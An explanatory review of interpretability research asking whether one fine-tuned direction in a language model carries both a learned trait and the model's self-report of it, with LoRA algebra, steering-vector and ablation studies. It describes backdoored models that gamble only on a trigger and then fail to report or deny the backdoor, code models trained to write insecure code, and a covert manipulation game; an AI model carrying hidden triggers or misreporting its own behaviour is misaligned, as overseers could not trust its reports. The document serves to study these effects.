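# Does one low-rank direction carry both a fine-tuned trait and the model's report of it?

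## What does it mean for one direction to carry a trait and its self-report?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. This can leave the model with a new tendency, such as preferring gambles to sure things or writing code with security holes. Since early 2025 researchers have known that such a model will often describe the new tendency when someone asks, even if no training example described it. They call this behavioural self-awareness, a term that does not imply consciousness. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) defines it as the ability to describe learned behaviours that the training data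 demonstrated only implicitly.

The fine-tuned trait is a tendency in the model's behavior, and the self-report is what the model says about its own tendencies when asked. An edit that can only push the model's internal activity along one fixed line is sometimes enough to produce both. Whether this means the trait and the report are a single thing inside the model depends on what such an edit does. Explaining that requires some background on the original experiment and a little linear algebra.

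### The risk experiment

Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao, Martín Soto and colleagues published the finding in *Tell me about yourself* in January 2025. Owain Evans, the paper's last author, described the design in an interview with Filan (2025). The team fine-tuned models on choices between a safer and a riskier option, and the training answer was always the riskier one. A typical choice was between a sure $50 and a 50% chance of $100. Other choices didn't involve money, such as one between a small house for certain and a chance at a big one. The idea of a risk-loving assistant never appeared in the data.

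The dataset had only 288 multiple-choice questions, according to the Alignment Forum post *Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness*, which reproduced the result on Google's 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3. In one question, the model must choose between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and a meme that will get either 1,000 or none, answering with a single letter. The risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B, so a habit of picking one letter doesn't help in training, and the only consistent pattern left to learn is the preference for risk.

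After training, the researchers asked the model about itself without showing it any of its past choices. The model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it called its approach to decisions "bold" and "risk-seeking", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues later repeated the risk setting, and they list typical questions in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). One is a forced choice ("Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"). For another, the model is told it has been fine-tuned on lotteries and asked which way it now leans. For a third, it rates itself from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking).

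The effect also appears outside gambling. Truthful AI fine-tuned a model on 6,000 programming requests answered with vulnerable code, again without labeling the code as bad. Quanta Magazine reported that when asked to rate the security of its own code out of 100, the model gave itself 15. The effect appears with another training method too. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes models that learned from preferred and rejected answers, ranked by an economic formula for risk tolerance. The model trained with the most risk-seeking version of the formula scored highest for financial risk-taking on DOSPERT, a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. It also gave risky situations the lowest danger ratings.

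How much self-knowledge this involves is disputed. Filan suggested to Evans that a model could get the right answer just by learning that the choices in its training data are risky. Evans accepted that another model reading the same data could predict the result. One of the team's own experiments partly supports this worry. When they asked the risk-trained model to describe "my friend Alice", about whom it had no information, it tended to call Alice a risk-taker too. When the training data also included characters with other habits, including a cautious Alice, the model told the characters apart and called only itself risk-seeking. Evans said "we don't really know" whether the basic result is introspection, in the sense of access to internal facts that an outside observer lacks.

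*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and treats the risk result as requiring privileged access. The Alice experiment makes that hard to accept as it stands, because a model's privileged access to itself should not produce confident claims about a stranger.

The self-reports also get weaker as the tendency gets more complicated. In a variant with a "backdoor", the model learned to gamble only if the prompt opened with a greeting. The team then asked the model, in general terms, whether some incidental feature of a prompt changed its behaviour. Backdoored models leaned towards yes more than control models for which greetings and gambling were unrelated, but Evans said that the results varied noticeably between repeated training runs. The *Interim research report* did not find the effect in Gemma 3. The risk result without a backdoor is therefore the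 better place to look for a mechanism.

### The residual stream and steering vectors

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token has its own running vector of activations, perhaps several thousand numbers long. This is the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel: each component of the network reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as a sum:

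h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token.

Each layer only adds to a running sum, so a vector that one layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Any number of later components can read that vector for different purposes.

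A direction in this space is given by a vector v, and the dot product h·v measures how much of v an activation h contains. Much research assumes that abstract concepts correspond approximately to single directions or small sets of them, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers apply this assumption by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + mv, where m sets the strength. They add the same mv whatever the prompt, both when the model chooses between two lotteries and when it rates its own appetite for risk.

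### From fine-tuning to a single direction

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers in the matrices that its components apply to their inputs. Changing all of them is costly. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, noted that every fully fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 has as many parameters as the original, 175 billion. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix W and trains a small correction beside it. For an input x, the layer now computes

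h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

If W is d by k, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. The constant α sets the scale of the correction. Training changes only A and B, which together have r(d + k) entries, compared with dk in W. If d and k are both 12,288, the width of GPT-3, W has about 151 million entries and a rank-one adapter has 24,576. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. Subtracting the correction after training restores W, so the adapter contains everything that fine-tuning changed.

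At rank one the algebra becomes very simple. B shrinks to a single column b and A to a single row a. The product Ax is then just a number, the dot product a·x, and the layer computes

h = Wx + α(a·x)b

The adapter's contribution is always a multiple of b, so b is its write direction. The input determines only the size and sign of that multiple.

Two adapters with α = 2 and b = (1, 0, −1) illustrate the range of behaviour this allows. One reads the first coordinate of its input, with a = (1, 0, 0), and the other reads the third, with a = (0, 0, 0.1). Both receive the same three inputs, whose third coordinate barely changes.

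| Input x | a·x when a = (1, 0, 0) | Vector added | a·x when a = (0, 0, 0.1) | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 10) | 2 | (4, 0, −4) | 1 | (2, 0, −2) |
| (−2, 5, 10) | −2 | (−4, 0, 4) | 1 | (2, 0, −2) |
| (0, 7, 10.2) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1.02 | (2.04, 0, −2.04) |

Both adapters write only along b. The adapter that reads the first coordinate pushes one way on the first input, the opposite way on the second, and not at all on the third. The adapter that reads the third coordinate adds nearly the same vector every time. When a·x is a constant c, the added term αcb is also constant, so the adapter acts as a steering vector. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as changes to the activations. A LoRA adapter changes them by an amount that depends on the input, while a steering vector changes them by a constant, which is equivalent to altering the layer's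 bias (the fixed offset that many layers add to their output). Real models' activations usually include a few coordinates that are very large and nearly the same on every token, so an adapter can easily reach the constant case by reading one of them.

A rank-one adapter whose strength varies with the input could in principle write strongly on lottery questions and hardly at all on questions about the model itself, or write with opposite signs on the two. If behaviour changed but self-report did not, nobody could tell whether the later layers had handled b differently or the adapter had written hardly anything on the self-report questions. A steering vector removes this ambiguity because its strength is the same on every input.

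Whether real adapters behave like the constant case has to be measured. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the risk task, among others, using a rank-64 adapter on one layer. They recorded the vector the adapter added on 20 tokens of a training example and on 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, then compared all 780 pairs. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, almost always had an absolute value close to 1. Training had therefore produced something close to a one-direction solution, even though the adapter could have used 64 independent directions. (A rank-one adapter would always pass this test, because every vector it adds lies on the same line.) But the absolute value discards the sign and cosine similarity ignores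 length, so this measurement shows that the added vectors lie close to one line, not that their strength is constant. Wang and colleagues write that the layer adds its vector "(conditionally)". Constancy can be tested by replacing the adapter with a fixed vector and checking whether the trait and the self-report remain.

### Which weights the adapter changes

The formula fixes the direction of the adapted matrix's output. Whether it also fixes the direction of the change in the residual stream depends on the operations between that matrix and the stream.

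An ICML 2026 paper, *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, works this out for attention. An attention layer has four matrices. The query and key matrices, Q and K, determine how much each token draws on each earlier one; the value and output matrices, V and O, determine what information moves and what the layer writes. The paper studies linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the usual normalisation of attention weights (the softmax). There the output at position i is

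Σ_j (q_i·k_j) O V x_j

where q_i = Qx_i, k_j = Kx_j and the sum runs over the tokens in the context. The theorem is that a rank-one update to the value or output matrix forces every shift in the residual stream onto one fixed direction, whatever the data, and that a rank-one update to the query or key matrix gives shifts whose direction depends on the context.

Substituting the updates into the formula makes the reason visible (with the scale α left aside). Add the rank-one matrix baᵀ to O, and the extra output is b multiplied by the number Σ_j (q_i·k_j)(a·Vx_j). Add it to V, and the extra output is a number times Ob, which is again a fixed vector. But add it to Q, and the extra output is

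(a·x_i) O V Σ_j (b·k_j) x_j

Here b is inside the sum, where it only reweights the tokens. The stream receives a mixture of the context's own vectors, so a prompt about memes gets a push in a different direction from a prompt about houses. Such an update resembles steering only if the inputs are alike.

The paper's experiments agree with the theorem. Value and output updates gave shifts of exactly rank one, while query and key updates gave more scattered shifts and needed larger weight changes to affect behaviour as much. When all four matrices were free to train, the query and key part contributed meaningfully, and its effect did not simply add to that of the other part. It is therefore not safe to describe an adapter spread over a whole attention layer as one direction. Linear attention is a simplification, but the argument for the output matrix also holds for ordinary attention, because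 the softmax changes the numbers in the sum and leaves b outside it.

Feed-forward blocks have a similar division. In most current models, the block computes a gated hidden vector m and then multiplies it by a last matrix, the down-projection. A rank-one adapter on the down-projection adds exactly α(a·m)b to the block's output. The contribution of an adapter on the earlier matrices passes through the gate, which reshapes it differently for each input. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, reach a related result by comparing small weight changes with small activation changes. They find that steering the block's input can imitate the form of updates to the earlier matrices but has no counterpart to the down-projection's term, which steering the output can supply. Wang and colleagues and Bozoukov and colleagues both put their single-layer adapters on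 the down-projection, where the one-direction description fits best.

Even there it needs a small qualification for Gemma 3, which normalises the feed-forward output before adding it to the stream. The normalisation rescales b together with the block's ordinary output by a factor that varies by token, so the resulting change in the stream lies only approximately along a single line.

### The question

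If one direction carries both a fine-tuned trait and the model's report of it, the trait and the report may depend on the same internal variable and the same later computation. Alternatively, one change to the activations could feed two separate computations, one producing a risky choice and the other producing the words "I am risk-seeking".

The first possibility is a shared mechanism, and the second is a shared upstream cause. We cannot distinguish them from the algebra, because b only describes where the adapter writes, and the two possibilities differ in what later layers do with that output.

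The question is still open. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) list three possible explanations for the mismatch that earlier studies found between what models say about themselves and what they do. The two outputs may come from different internal representations. They may come from one representation that separate pathways read out differently. Or the mismatch may be an artefact of how the model was tested, since a questionnaire item and a gambling task may not put it in comparable internal states. Adding the same vector under both prompts helps with this last problem by making the intervention identical. But the activations it is added to still differ, so a difference in response can come from the prompt as well as from the pathway.

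## Can one trained direction produce both the behaviour and the self-report?

The cleanest test is to freeze all the model's weights, train a single added vector by rewarding only the model's choices, and then ask the model about itself. Three studies published in 2025 took roughly this approach, and all three got self-reports from a single direction. However, some of their scores measure choices and others measure answers to questions about the model, and the papers are sometimes unclear about which they mean.

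### A vector trained on gambles

*Interim Research Report* randomly split the 288 gambling questions, using 80% for training and holding out 20% for validation. One copy of Gemma 3 12B was trained towards the risky answers and another towards the safe ones. With rank-4 adapters on all 48 layers, a copy got about 97% of the validation choices right. A rank-4 adapter on a single layer did equally well if that layer was between about layers 18 and 28.

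The copies also gave matching answers to ten questions about their own attitude to risk. The team measured the gap between the model's scores for the risky and safe answers, which can reveal changes too small to flip the answer. Single-layer adapters generalised to these questions slightly less well than adapters on all layers, though the difference was small for the middle layers.

To see what the layer-22 adapter in the safe copy was adding, the team ran about 90 tokens of a Wikipedia passage on poetry through the safe copy and the original model, and took the difference between their layer-22 MLP outputs at each token. Apart from the first token, every pair of differences had a cosine close to 1. These were signed cosines, whereas Wang and colleagues later plotted absolute values. The adapter therefore changed the output in nearly the same direction on nearly every token of a text unrelated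 to risk.

Perhaps, then, the adapter was doing nothing that a fixed vector couldn't do. The team tested this by training one. They kept all the model's weights frozen and adjusted only a vector v to minimise

L(v) = −Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i, v)

where x_i is a training question, y_i is the letter of the safe option, and p is the probability that the model gives that letter when v is present. They added v at a single position, the last token before the answer. They added it to the MLP's output at layer 22 because activations in the residual stream itself have a length above 3,000, and training seemed more stable with smaller numbers.

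The trained vector beat the layer-22 adapter on the validation choices, but by at most about two questions. A fifth of 288 is about 58 questions, and the adapter, at 97%, already got about 56 of them right. Even a tie would have shown that the model doesn't need the adapter's variable strength to learn this trait.

The researchers also built a second vector by averaging 20 of the differences they measured in the safe copy. When they added this extracted vector back in at various layers and strengths, it changed both the model's held-out choices and its answers about its own attitude to risk. This is the most direct demonstration that one fixed vector can produce both the behaviour and the self-report.

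The extracted and trained vectors had a cosine of only about 0.5 (an angle of about 60 degrees). They are clearly related, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But only a quarter of either vector's squared length lies along the other. The team guesses that many directions steer towards safety equally well, and cites an earlier finding of more than 800 orthogonal vectors that all steer a model towards writing code. The set-up may also explain some of the difference, since the adapter acts on every token and the trained vector acts on only one. Either way, the phrase "the risk direction" is misleading, because training finds one direction that works, and results obtained with it may not hold for another.

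### Two ways to get the vector

Wang and colleagues presented a fuller study at an ICML workshop in 2025. For the risk task, they used the same model and layer and found almost the same cautious words in the vector, so this part of their paper is better read as a continuation of the interim work than as an independent replication. The paper adds a larger adapter (rank 64), runs with five random seeds, an explicit method for extracting the vector, and two tasks unrelated to risk.

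The extraction starts from the vectors d_1, …, d_20 that the adapter adds on the last 20 tokens of a prompt. (On very early tokens the added vectors sometimes become much longer, which is why the researchers left those out.) They then look for one direction u of length 1 that represents all 20, in either of two ways:

- They take the first principal component, which is the direction along which the 20 vectors vary most.
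- They "unitize and average": they divide each vector by its own length and average the results, so that a few long vectors can't dominate.

The strength comes from projecting the adapter's outputs onto u and averaging:

m = (1/20) Σ_i d_i·u

The steering vector is the product mu. The sign of the principal component u is arbitrary, but flipping it also flips the sign of m, so mu stays the same. Wang and colleagues call this a "natural" steering vector because it comes from an adapter that could have learned something more complicated.

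Wang and colleagues also trained the vector directly, without an adapter, as in the interim work. They started from a random vector of length 1 and again added it to the MLP's output, before the normalisation step. For the risk task, they added it only at the last token.

The two other tasks also test whether a model can describe something it learned only from examples. In the functions task, the model is given inputs and outputs of a hidden Python function, which is identified by a random six-letter codename, and must later describe the function in words or code. In the locations task, it is given distances and compass directions between real cities and a codenamed one, such as "City 12345", and must later name that city and answer questions about it. Here the researchers added the trained vector only on the tokens of the codename. These tasks don't involve self-report, because the model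 is describing a function or a city, but they are useful here because they have the same gap between performing a task and stating what it was about.

On the risk task, Wang and colleagues found that a single-layer adapter did as well as adapters on all layers when placed at around layers 20 to 30, with the best results at about layer 22. A directly trained vector did as well as the adapters or better. These scores measure self-report, since the test questions ask the model to identify its own nature as risky or safe. Wang and colleagues give a figure for the model's choices only in a backdoor variant of the task. The evidence that a directly trained vector changes behaviour on the plain risk task therefore comes mainly from the validation result in *Interim Research Report*, so both papers are needed to show that this kind of vector produces both the behaviour and the self-report.

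The results for functions and locations are less consistent. For the function 3x + 2, an adapter worked best at layer 2, and a vector trained directly in the early layers also let the model describe the function. The extracted vectors worked too, but they varied more and generalised worse than the adapter. For Tokyo, both adapters and vectors reached non-trivial accuracy only in layers 14 to 16. Training on the same function with different random seeds produced vectors with fairly low cosines to one another. None of them looked much like the obvious candidate, the average activation on the function's real name minus the average activation on its codename.

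Wang and colleagues offer what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis" to explain the pattern. They suggest that the original model already represents the relevant concept, and that circuits for many downstream tasks use that representation. Fine-tuning finds a vector that moves activations towards the representation, so everything that depends on it changes at once, including answers that training did not target.

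### Rank one, and traits other than risk

Bozoukov and colleagues reduced the adapter to rank one and applied it only to the down-projection of a single layer. The second version of their paper, dated 10 November 2025, covers three settings from the original experiments: risky choices with Gemma 2 9B, insecure code with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, and a game called Make Me Say with Gemma 2 27B. In the game, the model tries to get a person to say a secret word, "ring" in one version and "spring" in another, without using the word itself. It wins only if the person says the word without guessing that it is the secret one.

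After training, the researchers asked each model about itself. For example, the coding model had to say in one word whether its code was vulnerable, and the game-playing model had to pick which of ten listed words it tried to get the user to say. Every number below is the proportion of answers the researchers classified as self-aware.

| What they added to the model | Risk | Insecure code | Make Me Say, "ring" | Make Me Say, "spring" |
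|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Higher-rank adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Steering vector extracted from the rank-one adapter (first principal component) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A single direction produces most of the larger adapters' effect in every column. It matches them on risk and code but falls somewhat short in the game, which Bozoukov and colleagues attribute to the game's greater complexity. The directly trained vector does at least as well as the rank-one adapter in every column, so the adapter's variable strength again seems unnecessary.

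The scores are reported to two decimal places, but the comparison is less exact than that. The rank-one scores come from the best layer found for each setting (19 for risk, 6 for code and 16 for both words), and picking the best of many layers inflates the scores a little. On risk, every method reaches the maximum, so those scores can't show whether one method is stronger than another. The main text gives the rank of the larger adapters as 32, while the appendix gives it as 64. Rank one also doesn't necessarily mean a gentle intervention. The constant α was 256 for the rank-one adapter and 32 for the larger ones, so the factor α/r in front of BA was 256 for the rank-one adapter and at most 1 for the larger ones.

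A more serious gap is that the tables contain no score for the original models before fine-tuning. When a question allows only two answers, a model with no knowledge of itself will sometimes give the answer that counts as self-aware.

The tables in Bozoukov and colleagues' paper also cover only the steered model's answers to questions about itself, although the abstract says that one steering vector recovers nearly all of the fine-tune's "behavioral effect". The 0.87 for insecure code is how often the steered model called its code insecure or the like. The tables don't show how much insecure code it wrote or how well it played the game. The evidence that one vector also produces the behaviour still comes from the work on Gemma 3, which covers only risk.

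### Each trait has its own direction

If fine-tuning strengthened a single direction for self-report in general, vectors for different traits should resemble one another. Bozoukov and colleagues tested this by training separate copies of the Qwen coding model on risk and on insecure code, so that all the vectors would belong to the same model. They had three vectors for each trait: the adapter's write direction, the principal component and the directly trained vector. The nine cosines between risk and code vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19.

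They describe these values as near zero, which is fair for most of the nine, but −0.27 is much further from zero than the value for two random directions would be in a model of this width. The signs also vary, so the risk and code vectors don't consistently align with or oppose each other.

Low cosines are weak evidence by themselves, however, because two vectors can point in different directions and still have the same effect. On Gemma 3, two vectors for the *same* trait had a cosine of only 0.5, and on the functions task, retraining with a new seed produced quite different vectors. In a second check, Bozoukov and colleagues removed from each risk vector its component along a code vector, and the proportion of self-aware answers stayed between 0.92 and 1.00. The reverse experiment on code gave 0.82 to 0.87. This evidence is also weak, because such small edits could hardly have changed the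 scores. Removing the shared component shortens a vector by less than 4% when the cosine is −0.27, and by even less for the other pairs.

The transfer test is more convincing because it compares effects rather than angles. When the researchers steered with risk vectors and asked about code, 18% to 22% of the answers counted as self-aware. When they steered with code vectors and asked about risk, 10% or 11% did. Vectors for the right trait scored 0.76 or more on the same kinds of question. These results also partly make up for the missing baseline, because they show that steering in an arbitrary trained direction isn't enough to get a high score.

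So the vector seems to carry the content of the trait, such as a liking for risk, rather than act as a general switch for self-description. This rules out the simple account in which training turns on a separate self-report mechanism, but the model could still have had such a mechanism before training, one that can read many traits from different directions.

### Behaviour without the report

In several experiments the model learned the task but could not describe it. The clearest case is the backdoor experiment on Gemma 3. Wang and colleagues trained the model to gamble when a trigger was present and to play safe otherwise. It chose correctly on almost all new examples of the same kind (validation accuracy was about 1.0). When they asked whether it had a backdoor, its accuracy was low, and lower than the original model's.

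This held for a fixed vector as well as for an adapter, which is odd in itself. The researchers added the same vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was there, and yet the model's behaviour depended on the trigger. Their tentative explanation is that the vector changes what the model attends to. In a later attention layer, the last token's query is computed from h + v, so its match with the key k_j of an earlier token becomes (leaving out normalisation)

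(Qh)·k_j + (Qv)·k_j

If Qv happens to line up with the trigger's key, the last token draws more information from the trigger. If that information happens to point towards risk, the model chooses the risky option. Without the trigger, no token in the prompt has such a key, and the model chooses the safe one. To test this, the researchers replaced the last token's queries with those from the original model. The backdoor stopped working when they did this at every layer.

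They call this evidence preliminary, but it affects how to read the rest. A constant vector can have very different effects on a lottery question and a self-report question, because it can redirect attention as well as change the output directly.

Why the self-report failed is less clear. *Tell me about yourself* had found only that models can "sometimes" identify a backdoor, and the interim team considered luck, the smaller size of Gemma 3, and a bug in their own code. A commenter on *Interim Research Report* suggested that training the model to be safe whenever the trigger is absent might also have taught it to deny having a backdoor, since admitting to one sounds unsafe. The team had already tried the original design, in which the model behaves normally without the trigger. With that design, a control model, for which the trigger had no connection with risk, did report a backdoor less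 often than the backdoored models. But the model without fine-tuning reported one just as often as they did, and the backdoored models had also learned the behaviour much less well. The team took this to rule out a bug and couldn't decide between luck and size. Full adapters failed in the same way, so these results don't show that a single vector was too simple to produce the self-report.

The functions and locations tasks went wrong in a different way. With adapters on every layer, the model could barely state what it had learned. With an adapter on one well-chosen layer, it described the function well and had some success with the city. Wang and colleagues think single-layer adapters do better because they avoid overfitting. When training can adjust many layers, it can presumably produce the right outputs for a codename without linking the codename to a concept the model can talk about.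 If so, whether a model that performs a task can also describe it depends on which solution training finds, and one-direction solutions may make an accurate description more likely.

A more recent experiment used a trait where behaviour and description are easy to tell apart. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a rare marker. They computed a direction for this behaviour by subtracting the model's average activation on ordinary prompts from its average activation on the training data. Then they added multiples of that direction while asking the model general questions about itself.

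With a strong push at layer 28, the model gave 99.8% of its answers in French, and none of them counted as a clear report. In one answer it denied, in French, having any unusual characteristics. A weaker push at layer 22 gave the best self-report result. The model answered in English, and on 8% of the prompts it mentioned the French habit in at least one of five attempts.

This is far below the near-perfect scores on risk, although the comparison isn't entirely fair. Kutsyk and Zieliński counted only reports written in English, which a model that has switched to French can't produce. They found their direction by averaging activations, not by training, and the behaviour depended on a trigger, a condition under which self-report was already known to be poor. Still, a direction can produce a behaviour almost every time and produce almost no self-report of it, so the success with risk doesn't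 follow automatically from steering.

### What sufficiency leaves open

For risk, then, one direction is enough to produce both effects. The researchers trained the vector v with a loss that depends only on the model's choices, so training would not build up a component that affected self-report but not choices. The shift in self-report must therefore come from something in v that also helped the model choose the risky or the safe option. A lucky random start could produce an exception once, but Wang and colleagues repeated their runs with five seeds. So the link between risky choices and risk-related self-description was already in the model before fine-tuning, which is the best-supported part of their hypothesis.

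The explanation for that link is much less certain. Their hypothesis refers to "circuits for various downstream tasks", in the plural, but a vector trained on choices would change both choice and self-description whether the two share a mechanism or only an upstream cause.

The vector may also have several parts. A commenter on *Interim Research Report* argued that it could carry different amounts of information about the tendency and about awareness of the tendency. Adding the vector would then move both in the same direction, though awareness would still require "something else". The argument from the loss only partly answers this objection. Every part that training built up must have helped with choices, but some may affect self-report strongly and others hardly at all. The post's author agreed that the evidence wasn't conclusive and suggested trying a trait whose self-report questions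 look less like the training questions.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes from the steering-vector result that awareness of a learned tendency comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. The result is compatible with this stronger conclusion but doesn't require it. A vector that made risk-related answers more likely in every context would also make them more likely when the question is about the model, without the model having to inspect anything.

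Sufficiency also shows only what a vector *can* do. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many layers at once, and on the functions task those extra layers led to a solution with quite different consequences for what the model could say. A model that became risk-seeking through ordinary fine-tuning might rely on a direction like this one, on several, or on something else with the same effect. Researchers can't find out which by adding a vector to the original model. They have to remove the direction from the fine-tuned model and see what remains.

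## What do deleting, projecting out and scaling the direction each test?

Researchers use the word "ablation" for several operations that test different things. Deleting the adapter removes what fine-tuning added. Projecting the direction out of the activations also removes whatever the original model represented along that direction. Scaling changes how strongly the adapter writes along the direction but keeps the direction itself the same.

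No published study appears to have deleted, projected out or scaled a rank-one adapter's direction and scored both behaviour and self-report. Bozoukov and colleagues trained rank-one adapters, but they scored only self-report, and their projection test edited a steering vector, not the model's activations. The studies that score both outcomes use larger adapters, or steering vectors in models that were not fine-tuned. Some results of the missing experiment can be worked out with algebra, and these related studies provide evidence about the rest.

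### Deleting all or part of the adapter

The adapter contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so deleting it restores the original model, and the trait and the self-report must both vanish. They would vanish if they shared a mechanism, if they shared only an upstream cause, or if the adapter had produced them in two unrelated ways. The experiment can catch a bug in the code, but it says nothing about mechanism. (Retraining is a different intervention again. Vaugrante and colleagues saw misalignment and self-assessment recover together under it, but retraining doesn't isolate a direction.)

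Deleting part of the adapter can be informative. If μ is the average input, the adapter's output splits into two terms:

α(a·x)b = α(a·μ)b + α(a·(x − μ))b

The term with μ is the same for every input, while the other term varies with the input and averages to zero. Both lie along b, so no projection can separate them, but a researcher can remove either one alone.

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) tested the constant part of the fine-tuning change both by keeping it alone and by removing it, using rank-8 adapters on every layer of 18 models. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning, and removing it still left 61%. The constant part is therefore sufficient for most of the gain but not necessary for it. On four simple traits, such as answering in a given language or persona, the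 constant part alone kept 88% and removing it left 33%, so the traits depended on it much more. Two other ways of removing the constant part on the tasks left 84% and 75% of the gain, so the amount left depends a good deal on the method. The paper didn't measure self-report. If the model's reports needed only the constant part while its choices needed both parts, then reports and choices would depend on different parts of the fine-tuning change.

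With adapters on many layers, researchers can also delete some layers' adapters and keep others. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) did this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, the closest study to the missing ablation. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters with hidden numerical preferences, such as the weights Gregor Samsa gives to the noise and price of a washing machine. The model saw only choices in training, and afterwards it had to state the weights. Atkinson and colleagues deleted the adapters cumulatively, from the first layer up or from the last layer down, and measured how well the choices and the stated weights still matched the hidden preferences.

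Atkinson and colleagues compared two stages of the same training run. At the earlier stage the model chose well but described its preferences badly, and at the later stage it did both well. The later model responded to the deletions five or six layers earlier in the network. They suggest that accurate reports emerge once the preferences are stored early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for describing things to use them. The adapters had rank 8 and were applied to every linear layer, so this isn't a test of one direction. The model was also reporting a character's preferences, and such reports may not work like reports about its own tendencies.

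Another problem with partial deletion is that the remaining adapters learned to work alongside the deleted ones. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a model with many rank-one adapters still beat the original model when its attention adapters were removed, but did worse than the original on one of three tasks when its MLP adapters were removed. If a partly deleted model stops describing a trait, it may therefore do so simply because it is damaged.

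### Projecting the direction out

Let b̂ be b divided by its own length. Projection replaces an activation x with

x − (x·b̂)b̂

which leaves nothing along b̂ and changes nothing perpendicular to it. Suppose b̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the original model's activation is (4, 2), and the adapter adds 5b̂, or (3, 4).

| Model | Activation | Amount along b̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Fine-tuned | (7, 6) | 9 |
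| Fine-tuned, adapter deleted | (4, 2) | 4 |
| Fine-tuned, b̂ projected out | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
| Original, b̂ projected out | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

Deletion removes the 5 units that the adapter added along the direction. Projection removes all 9, including 4 that were there before fine-tuning. The original model might use those 4 to represent that a question involves risk. Without them, the fine-tuned model could answer both gambling questions and questions about itself badly, for reasons unrelated to the trait.

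The last two rows are identical, whatever the numbers, because everything the adapter adds lies along b̂. Projecting out b̂ where the adapter adds its output therefore turns the fine-tuned model into the original model with the same projection. Comparing the fine-tuned model before and after the projection combines the effect of deleting the adapter's contribution, which we already know, with the damage the projection does to the original model. Only the damage is new information, and researchers can measure it by applying the projection to the original model alone.

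Projection is more informative in two other cases. The first is a model that acquired its trait through many layers, where we don't know beforehand how much of the trait b̂ carries. The second is projection at a later layer than the adapter's. If the adapter writes at layer 22 and we project only at layer 26, the layers in between have already used the direction and written their results in other directions. Anything the projection then removes must have depended on b̂ at layer 26 or later. If choices survived and self-reports didn't, the two would depend on the direction at different layers.

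However, the direction can return after being projected out at a single layer. A layer between 22 and 26 may have written a related signal along another direction, which a layer after 26 may convert back into a component along b̂. If the projection covered only the last token, attention can also bring in information from earlier tokens. Projecting at every layer and token removes these rebuilt components too. This tests more strictly whether the model depends on the direction, but it also does the most damage to the original model's other uses of it.

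Kocielnik and colleagues compared this strict version with a much milder one. They used four open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned, two risk-taking tasks (how many cards to turn over, and how many times to pump a balloon) and two questionnaires. In the mild version, they removed a component from the steering vector before adding the vector, but did not remove it from the model's own activations. This tests whether the vector's effect depends on content it shares with the removed direction. In the strict version, they removed the component from the activations at every layer and token, which tests whether the effect passes through that direction at any point before the answer. The strict version generally reduced the effect more. Bozoukov and colleagues used the mild version in their test with risk and code vectors.

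To remove several directions, Kocielnik and colleagues first converted them into perpendicular unit vectors q̂_1, q̂_2 and so on, then subtracted the component of x along each one, which gives x − Σ_i (x·q̂_i)q̂_i. Without that conversion, any overlap between the directions would be subtracted twice.

They also found that the amount of a vector a projection removes is a poor predictor of how much the vector's effect changes. Removing 5% of the length of one kind of steering vector reduced its effect by 59%. The small edits by Bozoukov and colleagues may therefore have been a somewhat better test than their size suggests.

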